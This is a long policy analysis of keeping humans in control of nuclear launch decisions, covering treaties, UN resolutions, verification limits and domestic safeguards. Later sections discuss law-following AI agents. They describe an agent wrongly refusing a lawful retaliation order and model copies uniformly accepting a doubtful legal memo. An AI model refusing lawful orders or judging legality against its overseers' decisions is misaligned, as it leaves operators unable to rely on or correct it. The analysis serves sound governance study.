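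It is much weaker for first use. The United States would be choosing when to start, so it would usually have time for another official to confirm the order. Allies might still worry, because the United States has long kept the option of responding to a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. But an attacker would have to bet that two American officials would disagree, and a threat that needs two people's agreement can still be frightening. Asking Congress to declare war first is a bigger change, because a long public debate could give an enemy warning and time to strike.

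Such a law would take a choice away from the president personally, so presidents would probably fight it harder than a ban on machine launches. The constitutional case for it is weaker for the same reason, at least when the president is responding to an attack on American forces.

AI could weaken these checks without anyone breaking them. The first-use bill that Markey and Lieu proposed in 2017 would not have applied if the president had determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear strike first. Warning software that wrongly reported an attack could therefore free the president from the restriction. A better law would require independent confirmation of the attack before that exception applied, ideally from evidence the software had not processed.

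A second official also helps only if that person judges separately. Suppose two officials would each wrongly accept one false alarm in 50. If their errors were independent, both would accept about one in 2,500. If both relied on the same AI-written summary, they might make the same mistake almost every time, and the rate would stay near one in 50. A consent rule would therefore work better if the second official were briefed separately and could see where the raw sensor readings disagreed, though there might be no time for either in a real attack.

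## Can nuclear-armed states bind one another?

No international agreement obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep a person in the launch decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to do so, in varying words, but each can drop its promise without breaking a treaty. In 2025, Mexico tried to turn the promises into a common rule at the United Nations, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the proposal. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but examining the software in a secret command system would expose how the system works.

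### What the United States and China have agreed

The News International reported that Paul Dean, an American arms control official, asked China and Russia in May 2024 to match the declarations by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no legal force. Neither government ratified it, and either could abandon it without notice.

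Donald Trump and Xi reached a looser understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that could refer to AI of any kind.

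As Bessent described it, the new understanding covers far more decisions than the old one but is much vaguer. Taken literally, it would rule out autonomous weapons that American policy allows. But "involved" probably means that a person has some part in the process, which a government could claim about almost any system. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so he seems unlikely to want the understanding in a treaty.

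The table compares these statements with the other international texts on the subject.

| Text | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the Seoul summit on military AI, September 2024 | United States, Britain, France, Pakistan | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
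| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | None | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | A recommendation |
| Draft outcome of the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | None, because the conference never adopted it | Nuclear weapons, but only in the first draft | None |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | Military decisions made using AI | None, and no agreed text |
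| Declaration by parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | None | Nuclear weapons | None for nuclear-armed states |

The Seoul statement is the strongest that any nuclear-armed state has accepted, because it also covers the information behind a decision. Sixty countries signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), but Russia and China did not.

The newest measure may be the weakest in practice. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons altogether but binds only countries that have none, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

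### Why governments voted against a text close to their own policy

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft that became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism.

In the resolution, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems until they eliminate the weapons. It also urges them to publish policies affirming that systems that include AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they carry out those policies, though they may withhold details for national security reasons. Despite the word "demands", an Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

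The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The American, British and French votes look odd because the resolution's preamble approvingly quotes the promise of human control that all three had made in 2022. They explained in one sentence of a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their promise.

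Their complaint is fair, because the preamble mentions AI's benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not its benefits for detecting false alarms or protecting communications. However, Australia made much the same complaint and voted in favour, while Japan cited the need for balance and abstained, so this omission doesn't fully explain a vote against.

A likelier explanation is that the three governments do not want the General Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons, to set rules for their arsenals. In the same statement they rejected several other disarmament resolutions. The United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US warning about "creating a global governance regime". Britain and France did not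 vote against the companion resolution, so their objection seems more specific to nuclear rules.

Russia was more explicit about who should decide. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that such discussions belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and that separating AI from wider questions of strategic stability was counterproductive. The delegate also called the draft premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations.

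Russia has a point about definitions. Switzerland voted for the resolution but made a related criticism, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that the text did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Yet six months later Russia used undefined terms itself when it declared that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces. Governments seem willing to use such terms in their own declarations, which they can interpret for themselves, but not to accept them from others.

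Compromise did not help much either. Egypt complained that the sponsors had made the draft considerably less ambitious to win over the nuclear-armed states, and that those states had still refused to support it.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, still consider the resolution useful as a platform for dialogue. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, where India said in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). As of early December, news coverage had not reported a vote on a successor resolution. A second vote would be informative mainly if one of the three nuclear-armed states that abstained, or one of the six that voted no, changed its vote.

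### The lost paragraph in the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks

Five months after that vote, governments had a chance to agree on human control at a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members hold roughly every five years. The five oldest nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept this setting, and the treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. A review's outcome is a political document that does not amend the treaty, but members adopt it by consensus, so all five would have had to accept the wording.

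The first draft of the 2026 Review Conference's outcome referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. By the fourth revision, the drafters had removed that reference and measures to reduce the risk of interference with command and control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They kept a milder passage about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

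No public account identifies who wanted the reference to human control removed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments about reducing the number and role of their weapons. They may have removed the human control wording too, or the conference president may have cut it to shorten the text, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. All five had already promised some form of human control, but none is reported to have fought to keep the wording.

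The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome because the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. If the two had settled this unrelated dispute, members might have adopted a document that did not mention human control.

The failed final draft would also have set aside time at the next review conference, in 2031, for members to question the nuclear powers about their national reports. The United States and Russia made their latest promises of human control in those reports, and diplomats could have asked what "in all cases" or "decisive" meant.

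### Why software is harder to check than missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows how inspectors can check compliance without learning weapon secrets. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads. It had to tell the other where its missiles and bombers were and accept up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile to check, and the host country showed them its opened nose with a cover over each warhead. They could count the warheads without seeing how they worked.

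A promise of human control is much harder to verify without revealing secrets. An inspector would need to establish that every path from the warning sensors to the launch order passes through a person. That means tracing each path through the software, including how the war room formats its messages and how crews recognise a genuine one. A rival who learned this could jam a real order or forge one, so the inspection might make an unauthorised launch more likely.

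Even with complete access, inspectors could verify little. The code they read may not be the code on the machines, and engineers could change it an hour after they left. Adding a way to bypass the officer in the war room might take only a small program and one connection, whereas an extra missile takes months to build and hide and requires a factory, a transporter and somewhere to keep it. The government could also run the bypass on a separate computer at a site that inspectors never visit.

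Cryptography could help a little. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes. A state could give its rival the fingerprint of its launch software, and inspectors could later check that the fingerprint still matched without reading the code. A match would show that the program had not changed, but not that it had required a person's approval to launch. Every routine update would change the fingerprint, so it would no longer match. Both sides would also have to trust the device that calculated the fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not reveal a second program elsewhere.

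Spies might be better than inspectors at detecting an automated launch system, because automating a launch takes many people and some of them might talk. But the Soviet Union put Perimeter, its dead-hand system, into service in the mid-1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. Accounts still differ on how automatic it was.

The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, are also not eager to work together on verification. In the same UN session as the vote on AI, both opposed a new group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The United States said verification helps prevent cheating but objected to the group's cost. Russia argued that a verification system makes sense only as part of a specific agreement, and warned that it would give no weight to the group's work. The Arms Control Association reported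 in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

### How arms control treaties end

Even if nuclear-armed states signed a treaty on human control, it might not bind them for long, because governments can leave most nuclear treaties lawfully and fairly quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START both let a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time after six months' notice.

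New START expired in February 2026 without either side withdrawing, and nothing replaced it. It had taken effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, which the treaty did not provide for, but said it would keep to the limits on numbers. At the review conference in spring 2026, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider a Russian offer to keep to the old limits for one more year.

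A treaty on human control could decay as New START did, losing its checks first. New START's numerical limits stayed useful for a while without inspections because each side could still observe silos, submarines and bomber bases by satellite. Satellites could not replace inspections in a treaty on human control, because images don't show whether a person must still approve a launch.

The notice period would still be useful. A leader can drop a national promise secretly in a day, while withdrawing from a treaty is public and takes months. Other governments would have time to object and ask what had changed. But many crises last less than three months, and a leader who urgently wanted automatic retaliation might break the treaty rather than wait.

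In the United States, a treaty would be easier to abandon than a statute. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to stop one from doing so. If the United States ever joined a treaty on human control, Congress could therefore make the ban last longer by also passing it as a statute that would still apply if the country left the treaty.

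### What states could do without inspections

Matching declarations are the easiest option, and there is a fairly close precedent. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither could check whether the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations but gave almost no protection in a crisis. A declaration on human control could do slightly more if it kept governments from connecting AI to their launch systems, because adding that connection would take longer than restoring a target.

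Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists uneven commitments among the limits of resolution 80/23. Governments could make these commitments more even without conceding much. China could extend its promise of human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the information behind that decision, as the United States, Britain and France have. Israel and North Korea, which have made no such promise, could make one.

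Exchanges on procedure would go further. Officials could tell one another how many people must act between a warning and a launch order, whether this changes at a higher level of alert, and how they test new warning software. Much of the American procedure is already public, so the United States would reveal less than China would. A government could lie, but the lie would have to fit whatever its rival's intelligence services learned. Even a partly truthful exchange might correct a false belief that the other side had automated.

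There is no obvious forum for this. Experts from the five recognised nuclear powers hold a dialogue on nuclear risk, but it did not cover AI as of early 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks among all five, and Russia has said it prefers discussions among nuclear-armed states. China is the main obstacle. Its delegate told the review conference that it had no interest in the talks the United States proposed, and it sees them as a way for the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. The United States and China might therefore make more progress in talks between themselves, as they did in 2024.

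States need to agree on even less to set up incident channels. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good model, although it predates modern AI. Each country must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also agrees to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. The agreement has no end date. China is not a party, but the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

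Such a channel could be useful if, for example, a software fault put Chinese forces on alert and American satellites detected the change, because Beijing could explain what had happened without revealing the code. It would help much less during an apparent attack, because an attacker would also claim that the missiles on the screen were a mistake. Governments may also resent being asked about such incidents. After the American false alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger, and Washington rejected the complaint.

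### A treaty limited to the launch decision

The most promising treaty would be narrow. It could use the same rule as an American statute and ban states from building or connecting a system that can start a launch order unless a person has decided on that launch. Because the rule would cover how systems are connected rather than the technology they use, the drafters would not have to define artificial intelligence, which would remove part of Russia's objection. States could keep both their early warning software and their plans secret.

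The parties to a treaty would still have to agree on what counts as a person's decision. An officer who must launch whenever a light turns green is not deciding anything. Russia is unlikely to tell anyone whether the officer in Perimeter's bunker is free to refuse, so it might sign a treaty and interpret it as allowing everything it already has. Such a treaty would still be useful if it discouraged further automation, but the other parties would be unwise to assume that Russia had dismantled anything.

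Like the Senate committee's ban, a narrow treaty would leave out warning and advice software. Covering that software would require definitions, testing standards and probably access to secret equipment, which would make the talks much less likely to succeed. It seems better to agree on the launch decision first and deal with the rest through exchanges on procedure.

Who negotiates matters as much as what the negotiations cover. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. A proposal by seven countries to begin negotiating rules failed, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.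 Negotiations among a few nuclear-armed states would have fewer parties able to block an agreement, but countries without nuclear weapons would have no say over a risk they share.

India might be a useful early participant. In October 2026 it said it was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would require less of India, since it already says that humans should make the decision to launch. Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse human control, so the two rivals' stated positions are at least compatible.

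### Would a state comply if nobody could check?

Some states may comply with a ban on automated launch systems out of self-interest, even if compliance is not verified. A government that secretly automates its launch system gains much less than it would by secretly exceeding a limit on warheads, and it risks the system starting a war by mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state faces a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a surprise attack by an enemy hoping to destroy its leadership and escape retaliation. An automatic retaliation system would deter that attack completely, but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching in error. Building it would replace one risk of nuclear war with another five times as large. A leader who accepted these figures would keep people in control of launches whether or not a treaty required it.

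Secrecy also removes one of the main reasons to automate. A state that wants to frighten an opponent with an automatic threat has to tell the opponent about it, which would publicly break the treaty. Only a state that wants to be sure of retaliating could benefit from cheating in secret.

Suspecting that a rival has cheated by automating its launch decisions is a poor reason for a state to do the same. A second automated system would not stop the first from launching by mistake, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter a malfunction. In the example, two automated states would face a combined risk of accidental war of about 1 in 500 a year, and more if one system's error could set off the other. The rival's automation would be a reason for the state to make its own command posts and missiles harder to destroy. Leaders may disagree, particularly if they take the rival's system as a sign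 that it is preparing to strike.

In a severe crisis, self-interest could instead favour switching on an automatic launch system. If the chance of a surprise attack rose to 1 in 100 over a month and switching the system on would halve it, the system would remove a risk of 1 in 200. Its chance of launching in error is about 1 in 12,000 in an ordinary month, and would still be only about 1 in 1,200 if the crisis made an error ten times as likely. On these figures, switching it on looks sensible, provided that the leader can judge both the chance of attack and the reliability of an untested machine. A leader is unlikely to be able to judge either during a crisis, but a frightened one might feel sure of both.

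A state might honour the treaty for years while keeping a system ready in case it changed its mind. The ban would have to cover building and connecting such a system, as well as turning it on. Other governments also have the best chance of discovering the system while it is being built, because building it takes longer and involves more people than turning it on.

The history of biological weapons gives some reason to doubt that self-interest will restrain states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspections, partly because governments thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret programme until the early 1990s. Ken Alibek, who helped to lead it, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Disease, like a faulty launch system, can harm the country that prepares to use it, but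 this risk did not stop Soviet officials who were convinced that the United States had cheated first.

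## Which safeguards would still work if a government dropped the rules?

A government determined to automate its launch decision would still need unlocked weapons, working software and people willing to help, even if it ignored laws, treaties and its own interest in avoiding an accidental war. Several safeguards on these could slow the government down or alert people outside the executive, but none could stop it permanently. Officers and engineers who refused to cooperate could probably cause the longest delay, but AI could take over much of their work.

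| Safeguard | Effect on a government changing its own system | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Almost none, because the government holds the codes | The president and defence secretary |
| Warning and launch equipment with no connection between them | Delays the change, and may reveal it if the new equipment needs money from Congress | The defence secretary |
| Officers and engineers who refuse | Delays the change, and reveals it if someone talks | The president, by replacing them with other people or with AI |
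| Limits set by an AI supplier | Delays the change, and reveals it if the dispute becomes public | The government, by switching supplier, or the supplier itself |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Blocks unlawful steps, but only until the law or its official interpretation changes | Congress, government lawyers, or whoever chooses the model |

### Coded locks and separate equipment

The United States introduced permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, because it had placed many of those weapons with NATO forces in Europe. Documents at the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

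In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, including those for American forces. He noted in the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money from Congress for them. Fourteen months later, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to fit locks to the Minuteman, a land-based missile kept in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

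A president had locks put on nuclear weapons to control who else could use them, and they still serve that purpose. A lock checks only the code, not who or what sent it. The Pentagon's war room holds the unlock codes, so a defence secretary could give them to a program without anyone touching a weapon. If the locks did prevent the program from using the weapons, the government could order a new design.

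A lock could restrain the government only if someone outside its control held part of the code. Congress might give half the code to an official the president cannot fire, but this would raise the same constitutional and military problems as requiring a second person's consent.

Keeping the equipment separate looks more useful. If the computers that assess a warning have no connection to those that format launch orders, a person has to carry the decision from one to the other. To automate that step, engineers would have to install new equipment at the war room and its alternates, which would take longer than changing a line of code. Congress might also notice if the work needed its own funding, as Kennedy's locks did.

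But a physical gap lasts only as long as people leave it in place. Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the "always/never" dilemma, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that procedures matter more than hardware in nuclear command, and people matter more than procedures (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). He warned that when senior commanders impose cumbersome controls, subordinates find workarounds that the commanders may not know about. A technician who had to copy warning data by hand every day might eventually run a cable across the gap, without intending to automate anything.

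### Officers who refuse

The same hearing was the first on presidential nuclear authority by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, was the only former head of the command to testify. He said the military must refuse an illegal order, even from the president, and that he had always considered judging the legality of a nuclear order part of his job. To be legal, an order had to come from someone with the authority to give it and satisfy the law of armed conflict, which requires military necessity, a distinction between military targets and civilians, and proportionate force.

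Senator Ron Johnson asked what Kehler would have done with an order that had skipped the usual process. Kehler said he would have raised a question and told the president he was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

If a commander refused an order, the president would probably tell the defence secretary to order the commander to comply, according to Brian McKeon, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace either of them, though McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. A refusal would therefore last only until the president found someone willing to obey. That might take days or weeks in peacetime, but during an attack there would be no time to replace anyone.

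Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered when officers report an incoming attack. When a president demands a strike without warning, many people have to cooperate, and they have time to ask why. An order to build an automatic launch system would be closer to the second case, because the work would take months or years and give officers and engineers many chances to object.

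Their legal position would be weaker than Kehler's. The duty to disobey applies only to unlawful orders, and a government that had dropped its rules could make building the system lawful. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence under military law, so an officer who refused might face a court martial. The officer could still argue there that the system would breach the law of armed conflict, because nobody would judge at the time of launch whether the strike was necessary or proportionate. The administration could reply that lawyers had already approved every option the software could select. Kehler told the senators that legal advisers vet options in advance, and that an attack warning would put commanders into a "playbook" of such options. The officer seems to have the better argument, because approving a response to a certain kind of attack does not establish that such an attack is happening.

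Some officials have gone further than the law required. In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger worried about what orders Nixon might give. According to Time, Schlesinger reportedly required that either he or Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, clear certain presidential orders, especially nuclear ones. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office writes that he ensured Nixon gave the military no improper orders in his last days in office.

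It is hard to know how much danger Schlesinger averted. History News Network reports that, apart from Schlesinger's own remarks, no evidence has emerged that Nixon or his staff considered using the military to keep him in power. Nobody found out whether commanders would have followed Schlesinger's instruction over a direct order from the president. If the reports are right, one official also changed who could authorise a nuclear launch, and did so without a vote, a published rule or the president's consent, which means another official could loosen the procedure just as quietly.

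Automating nuclear launch removes the people who could refuse to carry it out at the time. Nobody would be in Stanislav Petrov's position, able to doubt the warning and report a malfunction. The last people able to refuse would be those who built, tested and approved the system, perhaps years earlier.

AI could also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating the launch decision takes 30 people, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing publicly or telling a congressional committee. The chance that at least one does so is about 79%. If AI does most of the engineering and legal work and only five people are needed, that chance falls to about 23%. A president could lower it further by picking only loyal people. If each person's chance were 1%, the chance that at least one does so would be about 26% with 30 people and 5% with five.

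Feaver said that engineers had been able for decades to build a launch system that works without people, and that every generation of leaders had thought building one would be extremely foolish. Their judgment has been a stronger safeguard than any single officer's refusal, but a new generation of leaders could judge differently.

### Limits set by AI companies

A company can refuse to supply AI for a purpose the government considers lawful, as Anthropic did with fully autonomous weapons. The government can respond by removing the company's models from its systems.

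A company's terms apply only to its own products, and the Pentagon has also given contracts to three of Anthropic's competitors. The government could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where the developer could not see what the model was doing or switch it off. A company under commercial pressure could also change its terms, perhaps faster than a government could change a law.

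A simple automatic trigger might not need an advanced model. AI suppliers probably have more influence over software that interprets warnings, plans strikes or writes code, because the quality of the model matters more for those tasks. But a ban on use in autonomous weapons would not clearly cover that software, because a program that ranks a president's options is not a weapon. A company that wanted to keep its models out of nuclear decisions would have to explicitly prohibit their use for warning and planning in its terms of use.

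How quickly the government could replace a supplier depends on how deeply it has built the supplier's model into its systems. The president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security allows exceptions of up to a year when agencies have to end a supplier's contract, which suggests officials expect some replacements to take months. Replacing a model in a nuclear system could take longer. Kehler told the senators that sensors and communications links used in nuclear decisions need special certification, and a new model might also need testing.

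An AI supplier may be most useful as a source of information. The public learned much about the Pentagon's plans because Anthropic objected and then sued. But a supplier can only play this role if it knows what its model is used for, and the Pentagon might not tell it about a classified nuclear project.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its user and the risk of being caught is low enough. The paper argues that the case for this design is strongest in government, because fear of prison or a lawsuit restrains human officials but not software.

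*AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter article by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), calls for checking that AI agents obey the law before giving them government power. The longer proposal suggests a test with a minimum score. Congress could also require the government to run its agents on chips that accept only certified agents.

O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent to read the law, reason about it, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases, rather than follow a fixed list of rules programmed in by developers. This makes it more adaptable, but an agent that had refused to automate a launch could then agree to do it if Congress repealed the ban. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an immoral act can be legal, or even compulsory, and they do not argue that the law should be an agent's only constraint.

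No American statute forbids software from ordering a nuclear launch, so a law-abiding AI agent would have few grounds today for refusing to help build such a system. It could still insist on legal procedure, for example by refusing to implement a new nuclear employment strategy until the president had reported to Congress and waited 60 days, or by refusing to use money that Congress had provided for something else. That would delay the change and make it harder to hide. If Congress passed a ban, the agent would have much stronger grounds for refusing.

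The executive could also leave the law in place but reinterpret it. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to reject such an interpretation. They suggest, among other things, that an agent should predict how a court would rule, but they concede that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. Secret launch procedures are a good example.

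An AI agent's response to a launch order could depend on how it interpreted Section 1638, Congress's policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons. An agent that read the text narrowly might accept a launch order started by software, while one that considered its purpose would probably refuse. Legal scholars and computer scientists discussed the choice between these two ways of reading the law at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Whoever made that choice for a nuclear system could determine whether it would obey a launch order before anyone gave one.

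Copies of a model are also less independent than people. If 30 engineers read a doubtful legal memo, a few might reject it, but 30 copies of one model would probably all accept it or all reject it. The 2025 proposal suggests panels of randomly chosen judges to avoid a similar danger, that a single judge could change how every agent reads the law. But a classified memo would probably never come before such a panel.

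Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow any set of rules. It might break the law, or it might refuse a lawful order. The workshop's participants considered an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the troops relying on it. Similarly, an agent in a nuclear force could block a valid order to retaliate. An enemy who knew how to cause that refusal might be tempted to strike first.

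Law-following agents therefore seem better suited to building and maintaining the launch system than to operating it. An agent that wrongly refused to write some code would delay engineers by a few hours or days. If an agent correctly refused to connect the warning software to the launch equipment, officials would have to find someone else to do it.

A developer could instead train a model never to help automate a launch, whatever the law allowed. That refusal would survive a repeal, but the government could switch to another model. Training the model this way would also let a company's values override a lawful decision by elected officials, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to constrain models by law. A law-following model should meet the Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use", because it refuses only unlawful uses, but the Pentagon might not want a model that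 judges legality for itself.

### Making a change slow and visible

The best combination of safeguards would slow changes to the launch system without slowing a launch. The government could keep warning and launch equipment physically separate, and Congress could fund any connection between them as its own budget item. Officials from several organisations would have to approve a connection before engineers added it, and each official would have a legal right to tell the defence committees about it. Only people would work on the connection, while AI agents elsewhere in the project would refuse and report unlawful instructions. A 60-day waiting period would give Congress time to respond.

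A government could drop the approvals and the waiting period, since they are rules too, but it would still need time to find people and install the equipment. That delay would help most in a crisis, when a frightened leader is most likely to want automatic retaliation and may have only days to arrange it. It would help much less if the government had already prepared the connection quietly in peacetime.

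Keeping a person between the warning and the launch order would not make the forces less ready than they are today, because people already do that job, though it would give up whatever time automation might save. Adding a new check would reduce readiness. On Bruce Blair's timetable, the land-based missiles start leaving their silos about five minutes before the first enemy warheads arrive, so a one-minute check would use a fifth of that margin. The delay would matter much less for submarines at sea.

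Delaying changes could also leave a known fault in place. If engineers found that a warning program was producing false alarms, waiting 60 days to fix it could be more dangerous than making the change. Congress could exempt repairs that return a system to its approved design, and keep the wait for any new connection between warning and launch systems. Officials might then describe a new connection as a repair, so someone outside the project would have to check the claim.

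Kehler warned Congress that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis in the nuclear forces at a critical moment. A public argument over whether officers should obey could have that effect, which is a good reason to settle objections while engineers are still designing the system.

Feaver advised spending money to give the president more time to decide. He suggested better missile defences against a small attack, such as one from North Korea, and communications that would let the president reach every relevant adviser in an emergency. Both would be expensive, and defences that stopped a few missiles would not stop a large Russian attack. But a president with more time would have less reason to automate the decision.
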